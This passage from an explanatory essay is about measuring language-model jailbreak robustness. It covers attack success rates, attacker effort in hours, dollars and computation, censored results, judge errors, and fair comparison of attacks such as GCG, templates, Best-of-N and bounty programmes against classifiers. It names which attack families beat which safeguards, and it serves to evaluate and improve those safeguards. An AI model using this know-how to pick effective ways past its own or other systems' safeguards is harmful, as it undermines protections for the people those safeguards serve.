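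The ranking of two attacks can also change as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues found that an attack using random text changes was at first less successful against GPT-4.1-mini than one using a model trained to write attacks. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries, and at 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the trained model, under one of the two judges. A ranking based on one try would put the random changes second, even though they are more dangerous when an attacker can make a few dozen tries.

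But even a complete curve describes only one attack method. An attacker who keeps repeating it has the same p for a goal on every try, but can raise p by adapting. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that a hundred tries with random character changes achieved 3% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B protected by SAGE. With an attack that disguises the request's structure, a hundred tries raised the ASR by 62 points over a single try. Both attacks came from earlier research, so neither was designed for SAGE, but an attacker who adapts could switch from the first to the second.

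In system B, as with the invented chatbot, retrying alone fails on most goals, and the ASR never exceeds 10%. If the attacker finds a rewording that works 1% of the time on the other 90% of goals, a hundred tries with it on each will raise the total to about 67%.

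## Measuring the attacker's effort: time, money and access

When an evaluation allows ten tries, a model that complies on the first gets the same attack success rate (ASR) as one that complies only on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that evaluators should report how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it works. Security engineers already rate systems by their "work factor", the computation an adversary needs to break them.

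To measure an attacker's effort, a tester fixes what counts as success, often a universal jailbreak, and measures the effort needed to reach it. The usual procedure does the reverse, fixing the effort and measuring success. The result depends on whether effort is measured in time, money or access.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Activity that the provider can see and limit | Work done on other models, skill | Falls when attackers search more efficiently |
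| Computation | All the machine work, including helper models | Human ingenuity | Stays constant for a given attack, falls when someone finds a cheaper one |
| Dollars | Anything with a price | Whatever the tester doesn't charge for, often labour | Also falls when model prices fall |
| Expert hours | The work of inventing an attack | Differences between experts | Can fall to minutes once someone publishes the attack |

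An attack that uses $100 of model access will cost $50 if the price halves, even though the safeguards are no weaker. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to count arithmetic operations because the total doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone can convert it into money or energy later. But a count of operations doesn't measure a person's good idea, which may be the hardest part of the attack to obtain.

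### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert red-teamers needed 10 minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

Luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If both systems had the same constant chance of breaking in each hour of work, one would last at least 40 times as long as the other in only about 5% of such comparisons. However, the attackers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known attack, and the 7 hours inventing a new one. The comparison leaves out the time someone else had already spent on the public attack. If the new attack leaked, attackers might also be able to break the later system in minutes until its developer fixed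 the flaw.

The institute doesn't name the two systems, so the difference may partly be due to their coming from different companies, not only to their dates. Davies (2025) describes similar gaps in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours to jailbreak. On a single model, jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a long time for biology is weak evidence about a model's other safeguards.

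Davies attributes these gains more to investment in safeguards than to smarter models. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

He calls time to break a "pretty rough metric". It depends heavily on who does the work, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Those experts also develop more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve. If their methods had improved by the later test, the 40-fold difference understates how much stronger the safeguards were. The institute has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including these two.

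### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has recorded much larger amounts of effort. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

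Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task (their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417). No one got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to succeed, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the response. Sharma and colleagues attribute that result to the infrastructure rather than the classifier. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could have exploited the error.

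The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions, so its record doesn't apply to them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions that were practical or nearly practical to deploy. They set eight questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of them in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

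| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads responses together with prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four attacks on the version with separate filters got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the single-filter version did the same after 100 hours. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the production version, no attack got answers to all eight at half detail. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

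The production version has the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability isn't much data. At the rate for separate filters, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The production version is therefore probably better than the version with separate filters. The table can't establish that it is better than the other two, since their rates would produce fewer than two vulnerabilities on average. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments for the two-stage test.

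The type of attacker also matters. No participant in the bounty programme got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it. They needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

The reported result can also depend on how testers define a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues require an answer to every question, whereas FAR.AI sets its threshold at 75% of goals. Six answers out of eight is exactly 75%, so a tester using FAR.AI's threshold might have reported that someone broke the production version in 30 hours.

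### When nobody has broken it yet

If testers stop before they break a system, they learn only that a break takes longer than the time they spent. Statisticians call such a result censored. The same problem arises in medical trials when some patients outlive the study. Leaving those patients out, or counting them as dying on its last day, would make a treatment look worse than it is.

Suppose five equally skilled teams attack an invented system.

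| Team | Hours worked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Broke it |
| B | 10 | Stopped |
| C | 15 | Broke it |
| D | 20 | Stopped |
| E | 40 | Stopped |

The average time for the two successful teams is 10.5 hours, but this ignores 70 hours of failed work. The average for all five is 18.2 hours, which treats stopping as if it were success. If a break is equally likely in every hour of work, the best estimate of the average time to a break is

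total hours worked ÷ number of breaks = 91 ÷ 2 = 45.5 hours

A tester can also avoid assuming a constant rate. Four of the five teams got past 6 hours without a break. Three teams were still working when C succeeded at 15 hours, and two of them went on. The estimated chance that the system survives 15 hours of attack is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. No team broke it after that, so the estimate stays at 53% up to 40 hours, and the median time to a break must be longer than 40 hours. (This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine.)

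When testers find no breaks, the formula for the average time to a break divides by zero, but they can still calculate a lower limit. If breaks occur at a constant rate, the 95% lower limit on the average is the total hours divided by three. The production classifier went 1,736 hours without an attack that got answers to all eight questions, so its limit is about 580 hours. If the true average were that low, an attacker working for 40 hours would have about a 7% chance of success.

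This calculation gives every hour of work equal weight, no matter who does it. If a break takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, 300 people who spend ten hours each will never find it, even though they work 3,000 hours in total. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, so 3,000 hours would average less than eight hours per invitee. A few people probably worked much longer, but readers need to know how long the most persistent attackers worked as well as the total.

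### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures the cost, in dollars, of finding a universal jailbreak. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it broke known jailbreaks down into 67 techniques, such as role-play framings, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

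The 360 attack goals cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. To save money, FAR.AI first ran every combination on 8 goals per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new goals, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as universal in a domain if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

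FAR.AI calculates the cost in two ways. The simpler method divides the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The other estimates the cost for an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time, screens each on 8 goals, confirms the promising ones with about a hundred attempts and stops at the first success. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten separate weaknesses.

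| Model | Universal jailbreaks, of 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, of 500 expert | Average spend per random jailbreak | Imagined attacker, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206, biology above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581, biology above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 |

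FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lowest average spend as $24, for cyber misuse with Grok 4.5. For the imagined attacker, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but a developer deciding which domain to fix first would get opposite answers from them. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked across every domain. The technical report supports a weaker claim, since a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

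The $14,200 figure is a calculated lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal combination, not the price of an actual attack. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, the 95% upper limit on the share that are is about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to try at least about 330 on average. FAR.AI multiplies a number like this by the cost of testing each combination. Because the result is an average, a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. The cost limit is also the same for biology on Grok 4.5 as for every domain on Claude Fable 5, so it reflects the size of FAR.AI's search more than the strength of either model. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise the limit about tenfold, even if the model stayed the same.

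Some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. When FAR.AI's staff checked the automated judge against 600 responses they had labelled, it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, a method that worked on 90% of goals would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. The sample contained no real jailbreaks of Claude or GPT models, so the check doesn't show how often the judge would miss those.

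All 67 techniques are static. FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because they cost too much to run across so many combinations and goals. It says these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models with no known price.

The dollar figures cover model usage by someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the labour of building it and the value of experience, which was large. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with that knowledge could pay much less than $58.

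Adversarial Cost to Exploit (ACE), a benchmark from the security firm Fabraix, measures an attacker's effort in money. An automated, adaptive adversary attacks an AI agent, and the score is the cost of the tokens the adversary uses before it succeeds. AInauten's *Show HN* reports that, among six inexpensive models, the average cost was $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and less than $1 for each of the other four. These costs depend on the adversary's price and skill as well as on the target, so a better adversary could lower all six without any change to the agents. The ninefold gap between the two highest costs is therefore more useful than either amount.

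### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate how many arithmetic operations an attack uses. For a model with N parameters, processing L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations. They add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the attack, then plot the share of goals achieved against the average total per goal. Their main summary of this curve is the average number of operations per goal at which an attack first achieves half the goals.

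The attacks compared include a numerical search that uses the model's internal workings and a set of ready-made jailbreak templates. The table shows results on 200 HarmBench goals. Computation is in trillions of operations per goal, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals achieved within ten steps.

| Target | Search, computation to 50% | Search, ASR | Templates, computation to 50% | Templates, ASR |
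|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

The template attack and the search have the same attack success rate on the smallest model, but the search takes more than twice as much computation. On the 7B model, it takes about 18 times as much. Attackers who can choose will use the templates, so the extra computation the search requires gives little protection.

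Most of the rise from 20.0 to 399.7 comes from the larger model's size and would occur even if its safeguards were no better. The model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step of the search takes roughly 15 times as much compute. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the larger model is 20 times as resistant.

SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, resisted the templates slightly better than the original but was much easier to break by search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this may be because its training used attacks in natural language. They record an infinite cost when an attack doesn't reach 50% success, as with the search on the original Qwen3-4B. But they stopped after ten steps, while Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of search for 250. The result is censored, so "more than ten steps' worth" would be more accurate than infinity.

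The absolute totals are harder to trust than the comparisons. Given the judge's size and typical input length, the formula gives about 32 trillion operations for a single verdict, more than several of the totals in the table. The tests also covered only small open models and included no attacks tailored to a defence.

### What the attacker can see and change

Measures of an attacker's time and money are hard to interpret without a description of the attacker's access. An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies learns little from each refusal. If a new wording raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the attacker would need more than 20,000 tries with each wording to detect the difference reliably. If the system also revealed the probability of a harmful reply, or a filter's score for the prompt, one query for each wording could be enough. An attacker with 1,000 queries is therefore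 much stronger when such scores are visible.

Attackers who can't see inside their target can develop prompts on a model whose internals they can see. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their numerical search on the 0.5B model and tried the resulting prompts on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed system. The prompts achieved 15% of goals, and more computation on the small model soon stopped helping. Knowing how the defence works also makes an attack more effective, as Nasr and colleagues found with MELON.

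Access to a model's weights reduces the attacker's effort most. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that whoever runs the model can turn off any separate monitor. The developer also can't patch a copy on someone else's computer. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Closed models that customers can fine-tune fall somewhere in between, because fine-tuning can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

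For an open-weight model, then, getting past refusals takes almost no effort, and a more useful worst case is what the model can do once an attacker has retrained it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at biological threat creation, with access to a web browser, and at hacking challenges in a coding environment. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

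These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so this was a demanding test for 2025. But like any attack, the retraining gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. OpenAI can't recall the weights, so anyone who develops a better training method can apply it to the same model years later.

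## When two attack success rates can be compared

OpenAI assessed the risk of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, and most claims about safeguards also rest on a comparison. For example, a developer says a new model resists attacks better than the last one, or a researcher says a new attack beats an old one. The evidence is usually a pair of attack success rates (ASRs), but the tests that produced them can differ so much that the safer system has the higher rate.

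### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medical trials. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the new treatment could look better only because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients would not fix this, because the two figures estimate different quantities.

A jailbreak test estimates the probability that an attack achieves a goal. To define that probability, the tester has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and the attacker's access, resources and other conditions. The tester also has to specify how attempts are combined, since success on one try and success at least once in fifty tries are different probabilities. The judge and the list of prompts are only tools for estimating the result.

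Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs). Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the two ASRs are meant to estimate be worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each ASR estimate its quantity accurately. A confidence interval guarantees neither condition, because it usually accounts only for sampling error.

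A badly chosen list of goals can make an ASR invalid. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category "political activities", which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues later read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly have broken the policy for one, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two.

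The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. The attack succeeded on 96.0% of goals and ranked first of eight under a judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success. Under another judge, which checked for specific and convincing help, it succeeded on 2.7% and ranked last. On one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

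### One response against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Huang and colleagues' (2023) comparison of GCG with an attack they introduced, Generation Exploitation. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. For GCG, they drew a single response after a 500-step search for a string of characters. On Llama 2 13B, Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 89% and GCG had 31%.

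Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective, but their 89% counts a success in any of 392 responses, while GCG's 31% counts a success in a single response. If every goal had the same chance of success per response, a chance of about 0.6% would be enough to reach 89%. GCG could therefore still be much stronger per response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces during its search. This would give both attacks the same number of attempts, but GCG would still use far more computation to produce each string.

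They also reran the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 responses under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, so an attacker who kept trying could succeed on more requests. Much of the apparent weakness to particular settings therefore came from drawing many varied responses and counting the best.

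The same problem affects claims about more elaborate jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 methods about 50 tries per goal. On Llama 2 7B, the best method had an ASR of 88%, and most were below 60%. Their baseline of plain requests got only one try and had an ASR of 31%, which rose to 83% when Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 tries. Because the judges and temperatures differed, this rise does not prove that repeating plain requests beats most of the 17 methods. But a method's success can be credited to clever wording only if it beats plain requests with the same settings and number of tries.

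Changing the number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that hides the request in nested fiction with one that keeps rewriting it. On Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of goals with one response from the model, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When both were limited to five responses, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The five-response limit also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

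Two attacks given different numbers of tries can still be compared if the one with fewer tries scores higher. Suppose attack X achieves 60% of goals in one try and attack Y achieves 40% in a hundred. More tries cannot lower X's ASR, so X would still score higher if both had a hundred. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, make a similar exception for a method that is better on every dimension. Huang and colleagues could not use this argument, because their higher-scoring attack had more tries.

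### Judges that favour one system

Two tests can have the same estimand and still give different ASRs because of errors by the judge. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. With one response per goal, the expected ASR is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

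Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured ASR is still 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. It recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

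If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for α removes the bias:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction, in which the tester estimates the error rates from a separate set of labelled responses. A tester comparing two systems needs labelled responses from both.

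Judges can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as in writing style, could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. For a system with a true ASR of 50%, a 24-point increase would lower the measured ASR by 12 points.

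The judge in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* has a similar problem between domains. It missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cyber. At the biology rate, even a method that worked on every goal would fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold, so a low count of universal jailbreaks in biology may partly reflect the judge. The judge's miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were within two points of each other, so judge error matters much less when comparing those two models.

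A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Gao (2026) recommends it in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, after testing HarmBench's judge on 596 human-labeled responses. The judge was right about 90% of them, with a precision of 83.5%. But precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful, which was nearly half in Gao's sample. His results imply a false positive rate of about 16%. If attacks on a system truly succeed 2% of the time, a judge with those error rates would give an ASR of about 18%. Multiplying by 0.835 lowers this only to about 15%, whereas the formula above recovers the 2%.

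Gao also tested three small general-purpose models as judges, and they recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. With the instructions Gao gave them, each would have made almost any system look safer than it was. Gao found, as did Eiras and colleagues, that people can also deliberately make judges label harmful responses as safe.

### How taking the best response magnifies mistakes

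False positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR) far more when one success in many tries is enough, because each try is another chance for one. The table shows the ASR that would be measured for a system that never gives a harmful response, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

| Judge's false positive rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
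| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, an attack with a hundred tries would get an ASR of 63% against a perfectly safe system. An attack with one try would get 1%, so extra tries can make one worthless attack appear to beat another. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand, especially for attacks with many tries. The table may exaggerate the problem for a system that gives the same refusal every time, because the judge will probably make the same decision about each copy.

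In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with human labels. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. One judge picked out apparent successes, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or about 22%, were harmful by the human standard (the paper appears to attach its percentages to the wrong groups). In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision.

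This correction is too harsh when a goal has several flagged responses. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92%. Schwinn and colleagues recognise this and recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal. Best-of-N's drop to last place is therefore better evidence that evaluators should not stop at the first flagged response than that the attack seldom works.

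Schwinn and colleagues also ran four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless responses from the labelled set. The judges did little better than chance, a result that gave the paper its title. HarmBench's judge correctly classified as few as 45% of the responses in one group, compared with 90% of Gao's. The most likely reason for the gap is that Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that a judge had already flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals that judges easily get right. This doesn't show that judges guess at random across a whole test, but an attack that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of responses will tend to select the difficult cases.

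Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models from different companies scored the same 6,840 attempts. Four of them each rated between 58% and 67% of the attempts harmful, while the fifth rated 20% harmful. The majority may well be right, but Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

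### Repeating an adaptive test

A tester who has the prompts, the judge and the settings can repeat a fixed-prompt test exactly, but adaptive tests are much harder to repeat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in their position paper, now titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. GPT-Red has since weakened that point, but few outside testers have an attacker that strong.

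The result then depends on who attacks and how hard they try. Attackers who follow the same rules can differ greatly in skill, as the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios in Nasr and colleagues' competition did. Companies also update their products without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Rando and colleagues say this makes it almost impossible to reproduce results or make meaningful comparisons.

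Automated attackers remove some of this variation, but people still write their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used five templates to instruct an automated attacker. Different templates led to different attacks and exposed different harms. So two testers who use the same attacking model against the same target can still disagree about how safe the target is.

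Even an attack with published code can give different results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable choices of message format, character filtering and numerical precision, and the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. When they removed the system message, a block of general instructions to the model, the ASR was 47%. A researcher who beats a published GCG result by ten points may only have set up the model differently. Results also vary by chance, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines randomness in both the attacks and the judges. A hundred responses per goal in one run don't measure all of this randomness, because a second run of the search might find different prompts.

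The rule for when to stop also affects the success rate. Suppose half the goals are easy, with a 50% chance of success per try, and the other half are hard, with a 1% chance. If a tester makes ten tries at every goal, 25.5% of the tries succeed. If the tester makes up to ten tries but moves on after the first success, only about 9.5% succeed, because the hard goals now take up most of the tries. The tester achieves about 55% of the goals in both tests.

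If a judge decides when to stop the search, its mistakes can also hide real weaknesses. When it wrongly counts the third try as a success, the search ends, and a stricter judge that later reviews the response will record a failure, even though a fourth try might have succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues recommend saving every prompt, response and stopping decision, which would let a later tester see where this happened.

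### Versions, rivals and attack methods

A fixed-prompt test works well for comparing versions of one system, but the judge's error rates may change if a new version responds in a different style. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that their ASRs differed by up to 24% depending on the model, even though all four models came from the same Mistral 7B base. For new defences, they suggest checking a small sample by hand, such as 100 responses, which is enough to reveal a judge that has stopped working but too few to measure rare errors precisely.

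An adaptive test can also compare versions if the same attacker starts from scratch on each one with the same budget. Replaying the attacks that beat the old version is only a fixed-prompt test of the new one. Automated attackers are useful because a tester can reset them. People remember what worked, so whichever version they attack second may look weaker than it is. Using separate groups of similarly skilled people, or varying which version is attacked first, would reduce this bias.

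Comparisons between rival companies' models need more care. Developers prohibit different things, and a model shouldn't lose points for answering a request its developer deliberately allows. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend using only requests that most or all developers consider harmful. The tester also needs the judge's error rates for each model. A fixed-prompt test can then show which model better resists the listed attacks, and an adaptive test can show which held out better against a particular attacker with a particular budget. If attackers eventually break both models, that alone does not support a ranking.

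Many safety tests are also too small to distinguish systems with similar attack success rates (ASRs). Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 58%. If two systems with ASRs near 50% are tested on separate samples of 150 prompts, their ASRs would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing both systems on the same prompts can reveal smaller differences, because the tester can compare the results prompt by prompt.

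To compare attack methods, a tester needs to use the same target, goals, settings and number of judged responses for each, with the plain requests as a baseline. The judge's errors can also affect the comparison. Beyer and colleagues found that two judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. If an attack uses a judge to guide its search, a different judge should decide the final result, because the search may have favored responses that the first judge wrongly counts as successes. Beyer and colleagues accept that a small set of goals can be enough when the difference is large. If one attack achieves 45 of 50 goals and another achieves 5 under the same conditions, adding more goals is unlikely to change which ranks higher.

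## The case for reporting adaptive results, and the objections

The developer of the invented chatbot can truthfully report 2%, 30% or 75%. The argument for leading with the 75%, the result against an attacker who adapts, has five premises:

1. Readers take a safety number as a claim about what will happen when people use the system.
2. Some of those people will attack it on purpose.
3. Attackers choose whatever works and try again when it fails.
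4. For some harms, one success is enough.
5. Scores on fixed prompts don't reliably predict how well such attackers will do.

Ian Goodfellow supports the first premise in his section of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), where he argues that tests should approximate the conditions a system will meet in deployment. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the second by citing reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports show that such attackers exist, but not how many there are. Nasr and colleagues argue for the third and fifth premises, using twelve broken defences as evidence. Goel and colleagues relied on the fourth when they said that their jailbreak grade was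 not an assessment of risk.

A developer could reject the first premise and say that the fixed-prompt score is only for checking whether an update has damaged anything. That is a good reason to run the test, but not to put its score at the top of a safety report, where readers will take it as a prediction.

The fourth premise is true of fewer harms than it may seem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) mostly considers attackers who need a model's help over days or weeks, and one lucky answer is worth little to them. One success is more likely to be enough in a prompt injection, where the agent may send a payment that nobody can recover. A universal jailbreak can also be enough, because the attacker can reuse it for every later request.

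### Most users are not attackers

Very few chatbot users want to attack the chatbot, so a headline result about determined attackers doesn't describe most users. Goodfellow thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. In his example, training an image classifier against attacks reduced its errors under attack but increased its errors on ordinary pictures. This classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

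The break-even point depends on two quantities. If c is the number of extra errors per 100 ordinary pictures and b is the number of errors prevented per 100 attacked ones, then

break-even share of attacks = c / (c + b)

A classifier with 4 extra errors and 52 prevented ones, for example, would break even at 4/56, or 7.1%. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is a poor assumption for misuse.

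Suppose 10,000 casual attackers try to misuse a chatbot and 1% succeed. Ten determined attackers also try, and 90% succeed. The table counts each casual success as one unit of harm.

| | Casual successes | Determined successes | Harm if all successes are equally bad | Harm if a determined success is 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 9 | 109 | 9,100 |
| Casual rate cut to 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 9,010 |
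| Determined rate cut to 45% | 100 | 4.5 | 104.5 | 4,600 |

If all successes are equally bad, the casual group causes most of the harm, and cutting its success rate to 0.1% removes 83% of the total harm. If a determined attacker's success is 1,000 times worse, the same improvement removes only 1% of it. In both cases, the share of all attackers who succeed falls from 1.09% to 0.19%, so a developer who reported that average would claim the same large gain.

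The determined group causes most of the harm once each of its successes is more than about 11 times as bad as a casual one (100 divided by 9). For help with a weapon, the ratio could easily be higher, because determined attackers are more likely to have the skill and equipment to use what they learn. For insults or bad medical advice, it may be close to one. The argument for leading with the adaptive result is therefore strong for severe harms but weak for common, mild ones, where an average over realistic use is the better headline result.

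The two groups also affect each other. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who have no plans to cause harm may find jailbreaks and share them with people who do. If one determined attacker publishes a method that works 90% of the time, and a tenth of the casual attackers copy it, the number of casual attackers who succeed rises from 100 to 990. So even a developer who cares only about the casual group needs to know how easily a skilled person can break the system.

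### Attackers who take an easier route

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers would use the methods researchers were studying. Many papers on image classifiers warned that someone could alter a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. But an attacker who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues considered similar scenarios involving number plates, cheques and face recognition, and thought attackers would prefer simpler methods or ones that also fooled people.

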